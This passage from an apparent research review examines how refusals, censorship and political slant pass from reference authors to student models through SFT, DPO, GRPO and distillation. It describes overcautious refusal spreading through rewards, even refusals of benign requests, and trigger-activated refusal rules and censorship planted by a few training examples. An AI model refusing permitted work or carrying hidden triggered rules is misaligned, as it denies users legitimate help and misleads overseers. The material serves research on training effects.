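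Students trained by SFT on these teachers' answers, or on number sequences the teachers had written, refused 1.7% of prompts with the trigger, compared with 2.2% for untrained students. Students trained to match the teachers' word-by-word probabilities on the same kinds of prompts refused 20.5% on average. One of these students refused 85.5% of prompts with the trigger, the highest rate, but only 4% without it, so it had learned to refuse when the trigger was present rather than to refuse more often in general.

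If the training questions don't set off a rule, the teacher's sampled answers contain little evidence of it. The 85.5% figure came from a trigger made up of common words, such as "name", "difference" and "many". Ordinary questions often contain one of these words, which may slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training questions contain one, and it raises the chance that the teacher's answer starts with "Sorry" from 0.01% to 1%. The teacher's written answers to those 300 questions will include about three refusals, which a filter might delete. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is exposed to the hundredfold increase on all 300.

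Unlike a refusal rule, a broad tendency can affect every answer the teacher writes. When König and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction, each of the teacher's answers could differ slightly from what the unmodified teacher would have written, and SFT adds up these small differences. Mansurov and colleagues found something similar for knowledge. Teachers trained on the questions of a science benchmark raised their students' average score from 26.3% to 31.1% through ordinary written answers to other questions. Most of these experiments used a single training run, but the contrast with the refusal rule held for both model families.

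Real authors are cautious both in general and about particular topics. General caution should pass to the model through almost any references, while a rule about one topic, such as declining to discuss a candidate in an election, should pass through SFT mainly when the references cover that topic. The two kinds are probably harder to separate in real authors than with artificial triggers, because a refusal to discuss a candidate may come from a wider wariness of controversy, which would also show in answers on other topics.

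### When the reference is itself a refusal

All the students above learned directly from an author's text, probabilities or token scores, except the GRPO models in Kini and colleagues' comparison, which were rewarded for good reasoning. No student was rewarded for answers that resembled a refusal, so the effect of such a reward can only be inferred from the formulas.

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the reference answer is "I'm sorry but I can't help with that". The table gives an overlap score based on single words and word pairs, as in the earlier medicine example. The rubric uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights for three criteria: declining to give instructions (1.0), giving a reason (0.7) and suggesting an alternative such as a locksmith (0.3).

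| Student's answer | Overlap | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| the author's sentence, word for word | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "sorry but I can't assist with that" | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| the author's sentence and 32 more words, with a reason and an alternative | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| lock-picking instructions that share no pair of words with the reference | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding overlap with the reference answers would teach the student to refuse curtly, in the author's words. Rewarding exact matches would be even stricter. In Mansurov and colleagues' study, exact matching detected no refusals, even in the student that refused 85.5% of the time, because that student used its own wording.

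Scoring by overlap could also make refusals spread. Suppose 30% of the references on some kind of question are this standard refusal, and nothing in the question shows which ones. A student that always refuses scores 1 against a refusal and 0 against a real answer, so it averages 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. A student that always gives a good answer might score 0.2 against another good answer and 0 against a refusal, so it averages 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Training would then favor refusing every time. With these scores, that happens whenever refusals exceed one-sixth of the references.

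GRPO can reinforce refusals only if the student produces some. If the student refuses 5% of the time, a group of 8 answers has a 34% chance of including at least one refusal, and a group of 64 has a 96% chance. When one refusal scores 1 and the other seven answers in a group score 0, the refusal gets an advantage of 2.6, so even rare refusals could quickly become more common.

Chang and colleagues chose training questions with low initial overlap, which could add to the problem because a full answer hardly overlaps with a refusal. However, they also removed very short references, which probably excluded the shortest refusals.

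When the reference answer is a refusal, a reward based on its probability would favor reasoning that leads to a refusal. Suppose the refusal has eight tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.6 after the student reasons that it should decline, but 0.01 after it works out how to pick the lock. The other seven each have a probability of 0.9 either way, because the opening nearly determines the rest. The product of the probabilities is 0.29 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The average, which Yu and colleagues use, is 0.86 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. Both versions favor the reasoning that ends in a refusal, but the gap is smaller with the average, so other small differences could more easily hide it. VeriFree would exclude this reference because its limit is seven tokens.

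These rewards also differ when the author was wrong to refuse. If the reference is a refusal to explain how to clean a showerhead, overlap and probability rewards still favor refusing. A model that writes a rubric from the same reference might correct the mistake by requiring cleaning instructions, or it might make refusal an essential criterion. The student's caution would then depend on the rubric writer's judgment as well as the author's.

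## Does political slant carry over?

A political slant is harder to spot in a single answer than a refusal is. "Most experts support the ban" looks like a plain fact until someone compares many answers from the same model. Researchers therefore ask a model many questions and check whose opinions its answers match.

### Mixing two groups' answers

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled test. The researchers took survey questions that the Pew Research Center had asked thousands of Americans and kept those where the majorities of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans (200 questions), college graduates with people with no education beyond high school (156), and evangelical Protestants with everyone else (104). They used each group's majority answer as its reference answer.

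Liu and colleagues used half of the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets with the same questions, raising the share of references that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. This is a matched-author comparison in which one author gradually replaces the other.

The students were three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. All began with SFT, which taught them to answer with an option number. Some then went through DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. Only the last stage used the mixture being tested, and any earlier stages used an even mix.

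Let p be the share of references that give group 1's answer. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of test questions on which the student's most likely answer matches group 1's and group 2's. Then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

amplification = agreement − p if p > 0.5, and p − agreement if p < 0.5

After SFT, Llama's answers were more lopsided than its references, both when the references leaned toward the Democratic answer and when they leaned away from it. When 60% of the references gave the Democratic answer, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72, an amplification of 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. When 40% did, its agreement was 0.26, an amplification of 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

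The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures that contain both groups' answers. A student that copied each mixture's proportions would score 0, and one that always gave the more common answer would score 25.

| Training | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
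| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

All five training paths increased the imbalance on the covered questions. The average was negative for only one of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups.

Agreement on the other questions also moved toward the group with more references, despite the negative numbers in the last column, but it moved less and leveled off once that group's share passed about 70%. Averaged over all eleven mixtures, agreement was about 35 points from an even split on the covered party questions, 19 to 26 points on the other party questions, and 9 to 14 points on the other education questions. Party slant may have spread further because views on different political issues tend to go together.

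Real training sets contain mostly non-political questions, so Liu and colleagues also mixed the party questions with up to five times as many general-knowledge questions. SFT still amplified the imbalance almost as much as before.

### Why SFT and DPO favored the majority

The agreement score can show amplification after SFT even when the student has copied the mix of answers exactly, because the score counts only the student's most likely answer. SFT on a 70/30 mix should produce a student that gives each answer as often as it appears in the mix. If that student gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question, its agreement with Democrats is 1.

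The SFT students' probabilities fit this explanation. The students were nearly certain of their answers when all the references came from one group, and much less certain when the references were balanced. With balanced references, users will see both views if a chatbot samples its answers from these probabilities, but only one if it always gives its top answer.

Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing the students' full probabilities with the groups' actual survey responses. Amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear overall. This check also has a weakness. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose option A, and a student gives A a probability of 70%, matching its references. The student is 10 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans, which the formula converts to a perfect agreement of 1. The references had already exaggerated the difference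 between the parties by replacing each party's divided opinions with its majority answer.

DPO really does push toward the majority. In its training pairs, group 1's answer was the preferred one in a share p of cases. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero shows that training, if it ran to the end, would multiply the odds of group 1's answer over group 2's by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β controls how far the student may move from its starting point. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1. With p = 0.7, the factor is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, so a student that began undecided would end up giving the minority's answer about once in 4,800 attempts.

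### Why GRPO amplified least

The GRPO runs used a reference-based reward, so they test directly what other studies of dispositions leave us to infer from formulas. Each time a question came up, the program drew one target answer, group 1's with probability p and group 2's otherwise. The student answered eight times, and each answer received

r = 0 if it chose a different option from the target, and r = 0.7 + 0.3s if it chose the same one

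where s is the similarity between the two answer texts, character by character. A compromise option earned nothing, so the student had no incentive to settle on a vague middle position.

Apart from the small similarity term, the expected reward is the same as in the earlier calculation with disagreeing authors. It is highest when the student always gives the more common answer, which would give an amplification of 25 points. The two paths that ended in GRPO reached only 8.9 and 4.4 points, the two lowest of the five paths.

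Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's training signal weakens when the samples agree. If a student chooses one option 95% of the time, all eight answers will be the same in about two-thirds of groups, and the student learns nothing from those groups. At 99%, this happens in 92% of groups. DPO makes students very confident even when the references are balanced, which may be why GRPO changed so little after it. DPO doesn't depend on varied samples, so it still amplified strongly when it came last.

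The changing targets must also have slowed GRPO down. Suppose four of a student's eight answers pick group 1's option and four pick group 2's. Those that match the target get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. If 70% of the targets come from group 1, the average advantage of group 1's option is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. At 60% it is only +0.2. Most of the updates cancel out, so the student moves slowly toward the majority's option.

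The low amplification therefore isn't good evidence that GRPO represents minorities fairly. Most students began their last training stage with agreement near 0.5, and the reward would not stop agreement from drifting past p. Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.74 after SFT, DPO and then GRPO on 80% Democratic targets. Training probably ended partway between an even split and the extreme that the reward favors, so longer training might bring agreement closer to the prediction.

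Having the students write out their reasoning before answering, in separate runs, had a clearer effect. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 supplied a short rationale for each group's answer, and under GRPO the students wrote their own. Agreement on the covered questions then rose roughly in line with p, with little amplification. Students with more Republican references still gave more Republican answers, so the slant remained. Perhaps writing a rationale commits a student to one side before it picks an option, and which side depends on details of the question.

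### Opinions or option numbers?

One of Liu and colleagues' checks casts doubt on whether their students learned political opinions at all. When they listed the answer options in reverse order at test time, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too. A student trained mainly on Democratic references tended to give Republican answers.

The students had apparently learned, at least in part, which number to choose. On a covered question, a student could have memorized that the answer was 1. On other questions, a general preference for high or low numbers could look like a political leaning, because a group's answers often fall at the same end of the scale. For instance, the evangelical majority's answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered religion questions. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, though much less after SFT than after the longer training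 paths.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training handles conflicting references than about how political views spread to new topics. Option numbers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Liu and colleagues found that the preferences also passed to other students through free-form mathematics answers. Real reference answers are full sentences with arguments and loaded terms, so a student can learn more from them than from a number.

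### Censorship in students of DeepSeek

Chinese models offer a natural test, because some have a strong and recognizable slant on a few topics. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored, after removing any that a panel of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer in praise of China's position to 97% of the prompts, such as the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times, and refused to answer the rest.

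DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1 using about 800,000 samples. These students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same prompts, mostly questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. R1's rate is 100% because Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored. But DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of them.

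A case study on Taiwan shows that student models can easily learn censorship when the references contain it. Naseh and colleagues added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. They then tested the model on 200 other prompts about Taiwan.

| Censored answers added | Taiwan prompts censored |
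|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10, chosen to cover different subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10, all replaced with the same refusal | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten censored answers, about 1% of the training data, were enough to make the student model censor too. The censorship also spread to other sensitive topics about China, and the student began to skip its reasoning on some science questions, as R1 does when it censors. Its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. The student was Qwen, a Chinese model, and a student model from outside China might have needed more examples.

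A newer test used a teacher with an even more visible slant. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of requests involving claims critical of China, the largest gap among nineteen models. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the San Francisco company CTGT distilled this model into a student for financial calculations. The teacher answered that there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, while the student answered that there was.

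*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the company's test. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a topic sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, a famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of topic differed by 45 points. Every student's gap was within 1 point of GPT-OSS's, the American model it started from.

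This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China, and the teacher and student came from different model families, which makes hidden transfer less likely. Semafor also notes that the test covered only one pairing of models. The test shows that a company can distill financial skills from a censored teacher without importing the censorship, but it leaves open what would happen if the teacher also wrote answers about Chinese history.

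All of these students learned from a teacher's text or token scores, not from a reward for similarity to a written reference. The pattern resembles the one for refusals, where SFT passed on a narrow rule mainly when the references triggered it. A word-overlap reward would probably treat R1's stock phrases much like a standard refusal.

### Slant that was there before

A student model can pick up a political slant from sources other than the author of its references. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favorable to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English. A likely source is the Chinese-language text in such models' pretraining data.

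In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the left-leaning views that many studies find in language models. They had two language models classify large samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured the data's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compared it with the stances of models trained on that data.

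| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| OLMo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
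| OLMo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The OLMo 3 base model leaned the same way as its later versions before any SFT. If a model that already leans left is trained on a left-leaning author's answers and still leans left afterward, the author may have contributed little to its slant.

These correlations can't show how much each stage contributed. They are based on eight issues, and the pretraining datasets' stances had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so almost any of the datasets would have matched almost any of the models. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a stance is. If SFT doubled the strength of a model's stance on every issue, the correlation wouldn't change. This matters because the SFT data had the most lopsided political content, although it had less political content overall.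 Ceron and colleagues stress that they found an association, not a cause.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on topics such as abortion and voting rights, with opinions in training data and in a survey of Americans. The models' opinions followed those in pretraining data but did not closely follow the survey answers. They had no significant correlation with opinions in post-training data, which conflicts with the 0.96 in the table. For most of the models, though, the researchers had to use public datasets that only approximate the real pretraining data.

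The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining probably gives most models their initial leaning, and the Taiwan case study shows that a few references can still override a model's behavior on one topic. Ordinary references rarely discuss politics, and their authors mostly lean the same way as the student, so it is unknown how much of the student's final slant comes from the author.

### Measuring slant

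Researchers also disagree about whether questionnaires measure a model's slant at all. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 statements, then gives a score from −10 to 10 on an economic axis and a social axis. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected the results. Asking the models to reason in free text before choosing an answer also shifted their scores.

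Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the test's secret scoring rule by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, so each one has a large effect on it. Random answers produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Two students could therefore get noticeably different scores by chance if their answers have little to do with the statements.

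A score near the center is ambiguous too. Because Debevc and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options, a model that guesses or always picks the first option scores exactly (0, 0). A small student that seems more moderate than its author may not be responding to the content.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) instead put models into role-played conflicts, such as a dispute over a union at work, and raised the pressure over four stages. On a scale of 0 to 5, judges rated how firmly the models took a stance. The average was 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 in the role-play. However, the scores varied more between paraphrases of the same scenario in the later stages.

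The judges' scores skew liberal. On a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), they gave an average of 15.5 to an answer written to be balanced. Claude's score of 24.8 and GPT's of 29.1 are therefore closer to the balanced answer's score than to zero.

Claude and GPT would make a poor matched-author comparison because their scores differ by only about 4 points. Even if their students fully adopted the authors' slant, the difference could be too small to distinguish from chance. Llama, at 38.6, and Grok, at −7.8, are 46 points apart and would be a much better pair, although Grok's score varied widely from one scenario to the next.

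## What do pools of human annotators pass on?

Most of the authors so far have been single models with fairly consistent habits. Human annotators in a pool disagree with each other, the developer's instructions shape what they write, and someone has to decide how to combine their answers. A student trained on these answers can therefore pick up a disposition from one very productive annotator, from the instructions, or from the rule for settling disagreements.

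Some annotators write answers, which are reference answers in the strict sense and usually reach the student through SFT. Others rate or compare model-written answers, and developers turn these preferences into DPO pairs or a reward model. Others label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, and developers train classifiers on the labels. Researchers have studied labels and preferences far more than written answers, so most of the evidence in this section is indirect. None of the evidence comes from rewarding a student for closeness to a written reference.

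### Who gets recruited

Annotators rarely resemble the general public. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant answers in the *Tulu 3* collection. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that most of the 270 volunteers surveyed were men, though the survey went out on the chat platform Discord and so probably overrepresents the most active volunteers. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a DeepMind study, all the annotators lived in the United Kingdom and 81% were White.

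Companies also screen their annotators in different ways. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that OpenAI chose people who often agreed with each other, while Anthropic chose people who wrote well. OpenAI's annotators agreed 76% of the time and Anthropic's 63%. Selecting for agreement makes the data more consistent, but it can exclude people with unusual views before they have rated anything.

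An annotator's beliefs can strongly affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. The table shows correlations between the annotators' beliefs and their ratings, with a dash where the correlation was not significant.

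| Annotator's beliefs | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

A more conservative pool would therefore label fewer anti-Black posts as racist but more swearing as offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, as in an ordinary labelling project. Raters' politics no longer significantly predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts, but conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

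Balancing a pool by age, gender and race may not balance its beliefs. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to predict how each of 2,614 annotators in five datasets had labelled texts. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, and adding an ID number improved them much more. Neither helped with annotators the model hadn't seen in training. The demographic details had helped mainly when an annotator's combination of them was unique and so identified that person, which means the model had learned the habits of individuals and very little about groups.

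### What the instructions suggest

Instructions can make a varied pool of annotators write alike. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, which crowd workers had written after reading a few examples. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for a name with "What is the name" or similar wording, as did about 59% of what the workers wrote. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples shared one simple pattern, and 60.5% of the workers' text followed it. The pattern was much rarer in two datasets collected without examples.

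These workers mostly wrote questions. People who write reference answers probably also copy the examples in their instructions, and an example answer can contain a compliment, a warning or a refusal. A disposition copied this way comes from whoever wrote the instructions, so recruiting different annotators wouldn't remove it.

Parmar and colleagues also fine-tuned models only on items that followed the pattern. They tested two sizes of model on six of the datasets. The smaller model averaged 52.6 on new items with the pattern and 44.0 on items without it, while the larger model averaged 54.5 and 50.0. These scores measure skill rather than values, but they suggest that larger models depend less on the wording the instructions encouraged.

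Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave annotators no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 models about topics of their choice and rated the answers. Refusals lowered the ratings, and disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them by less. A student trained on these preferences would probably refuse less often. A developer who tells annotators to reward refusals of dangerous requests could get the opposite result from the same people. But refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

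### Who writes most of the text

Even in a large pool, a few annotators can write most of the items. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets that recorded each item's author. They trained BERT, a small language model, to recognize the five most productive writers from their text. Its F1 score combines the share of a writer's items it found with the share of its attributions to that writer that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

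| Dataset | Writers | Share of items by the top five | Recognition (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 70% | 0.76–0.91 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 53% | 0.80 for the most productive |
| MNLI | 380 | 22% | below 0.5 |

BERT also learned to rely on writers' habits to answer questions. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by writers it hadn't seen in training than on a random sample of the same size. To check whether some writers' questions were just harder, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of a productive writer's questions into the training data. On both question datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so familiarity with the writer mattered. On MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly among writers, the change was marginal.

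These people wrote questions, wrong answer options and short statements, not replies to users. But the same concentration would matter for reference answers, because SFT gives every token equal weight. Suppose one of 100 annotators writes 17% of the answers and ends each with "please see a doctor", while the others never do. If nothing in the questions shows who answered them, the student will learn to end about 17% of its answers this way. A developer who counted annotators instead of words would put that person's influence at 1%, which is far too low.

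### How disagreement is settled

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's answers to gender-related prompts. People who rated the same answer on the same quality gave different ratings in about 85% of cases.

Suppose 30% of all potential annotators find a certain kind of answer offensive. If three random annotators vote on each answer, the chance that at least two find it offensive is

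3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If 30% of annotators consider each answer in a set offensive, a majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators labels about 22% of the answers "offensive". With nine annotators per answer the figure falls to 10%, so adding votes makes the minority view rarer in the labels. Keeping every label preserves the 30%. Averaging ratings can produce a view that no annotator holds. If three people rate an answer 5 out of 5 for offensiveness and seven rate it 1, the average is 2.2, a mild objection that none of them expressed.

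Written answers are harder to combine because they can't be averaged. A developer can keep them all, and SFT then tends to reproduce the mix, or pick one, which makes the person who picks a kind of author too.

Ali and colleagues tested five rules for combining toxicity ratings. They trained seven models with DPO on the combined ratings, then used GPT-4o-mini to score how toxic the models' answers were.

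| Rule | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but part of the pattern may reflect the amount of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, while only about 15% of the 1,761 rated answers, or roughly 260, can have had unanimous ratings. Comparing averaging with using the first rating is better, because both leave one rating per answer. Averaging did clearly better, so the other ratings added information.

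The experiment measures how much less toxic the students became, but not whose view of toxicity they adopted. A student could learn a lot from minority ratings and still behave as the majority prefers.

Labelling projects often drop the most contested cases. In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) had a Democrat, a Republican and an independent label each of 3,750 YouTube comments as positive, negative or neutral toward LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. For their main model, the researchers used the majority label and left out the 11.3% of comments that had received three different labels.

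Even a careful tally of people's preferences can hide who is worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups of people who each pick one model for everyone, then checked how the wider population had rated that model. In the US sample, groups of 100 White people picked models that the population as a whole liked slightly better than those picked by representative groups of 100, but that non-White people liked less. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favorite among four.

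### Do students take on a group's views?

To see whether their raters' politics carried over, Pofcher and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3-8B, one on each political group's labels. These copies were classifiers and didn't write answers. The researchers then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

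If two raters agree on 70% of comments and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

| Pair | People | Models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The models agreed with each other more than the people did, probably because training averages out individual quirks and careless mistakes. But the Republican model was still the outlier, as the Republican raters had been. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since the people labelled 3,750 selected comments and the models 150,000 new ones, most of them irrelevant. A stronger test would also train two models on labels from different members of the same party, to show how much models differ by chance.

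Sap and colleagues found a hint of the same thing in PerspectiveAPI, a commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of those who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call the analysis a pilot.

With chat models, the measured differences between groups have been small. Ali and colleagues used DPO to train separate copies of models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about 5 percentage points) higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's.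 This difference is about a seventh of the reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's toxicity ratings, and less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote.

The conservative and Black raters judged the same answers more emotionally aware than the liberal and White raters did. Lenient raters mark fewer answers as clearly bad, which may have given the models trained on their ratings less to learn from. GPT-4o-mini scored these models, and in Pofcher and colleagues' study its labels matched Democrats' 59.6% of the time and Republicans' 55.2%. If its ratings of emotional awareness are also closer to those of liberals, it would favor the models trained on liberals' ratings.

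Simulated feedback produced much larger differences. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models with DPO on answers to survey questions. One copy's data took 90% of its preferences from simulated Democrats and 10% from simulated Republicans, and the other copy's data reversed those shares. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 41% of the time for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. The average difference went in the expected political direction in all five runs for each model.

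The simulation method partly explains the size of these effects. Each simulated Democrat preferred whichever available answer had the most support among real Democrats. This amounts to majority voting before training, so a view held by 55% of real Democrats could become unanimous among the simulated ones. Training strength also mattered. With a weaker setting, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

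Törnberg and colleagues also varied the pool, with one run per setting on an even smaller Qwen model. Raising the number of simulated people per question from 10 to 50, with the same political mix, increased disagreement between the copies from 20.6% to 32.9%, so the bigger pool passed on more of its slant. When both copies instead got feedback from the population as a whole, disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. The 3.8% is also a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance, a control that the main experiment lacked.

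Developers could also keep both sides' preferences and tell the student model which side each one came from. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mix in which every example named the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, while the small Qwen model did so for only 3–4%.

All of these students learned from labels or preferences. The closest case with written text is OpinionGPT, which *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares with ordinary prompting. OpinionGPT has eleven add-on sets of weights, each trained only on text from one group, such as Germans, older people or conservatives. A matched-author comparison would also require the groups to answer the same questions. No study covered here trained chat models on reference answers matched in this way, so the size of the effect for human-written references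 is unknown.

### When models replace the annotators

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models as annotators, which replaces a pool of people with a single rater. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three 7-billion-parameter models label tweets that people had already labelled. People had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion as against it. Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% that way, and Zephyr labelled 27.9%. All three models used the neutral label too often, which Kotte calls neutrality bias.

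Random error may explain some of the drop, because it shrinks the largest category. A model that labelled 60% of the tweets correctly and guessed between the two wrong labels on the rest would label 47% of them as opposed to abortion, which is close to the figure for Mistral and Qwen. But even guessing among all three labels would give 33%, so Zephyr's 27.9% suggests a bias against attributing a strong stance. Kotte tested only this one political topic.

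On other tasks, the same models erred in opposite directions. Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets, while Mistral labelled 60.4% of harmless tweets as hate speech. Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets was exactly right, at 43.0%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. Asking Mistral to reason first raised its estimate of the share of anti-abortion tweets to 53.9%, and reminding it about safety and fairness lowered the estimate to 37.1%.

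A model can also favor one side instead of drifting toward the middle. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, asked another version of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model to label political tweets as left, center or right, and it answered "left" almost every time. They then used 20% of the human labels to train a small correction to its output, which raised its accuracy from 44.9% to 65.9%. The correction makes the model agree more often with the people who supplied those labels, so it again matters who they were and how their disagreements were settled.

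Such errors also affect attempts to measure an author's slant. If a developer used Zephyr to check a set of reference answers about abortion, a strongly one-sided set could look fairly balanced.

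## Can values pass through answers that say nothing about them?

A developer who distrusts an author's opinions may not be able to keep them out of a model by training it only on the author's answers about chemistry and algebra. In the experiment by König and colleagues, harmless answers from a teacher with weakened refusals made students more willing to comply with harmful requests. Researchers disagree about when and why such subliminal learning happens.

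### Owls in number sequences

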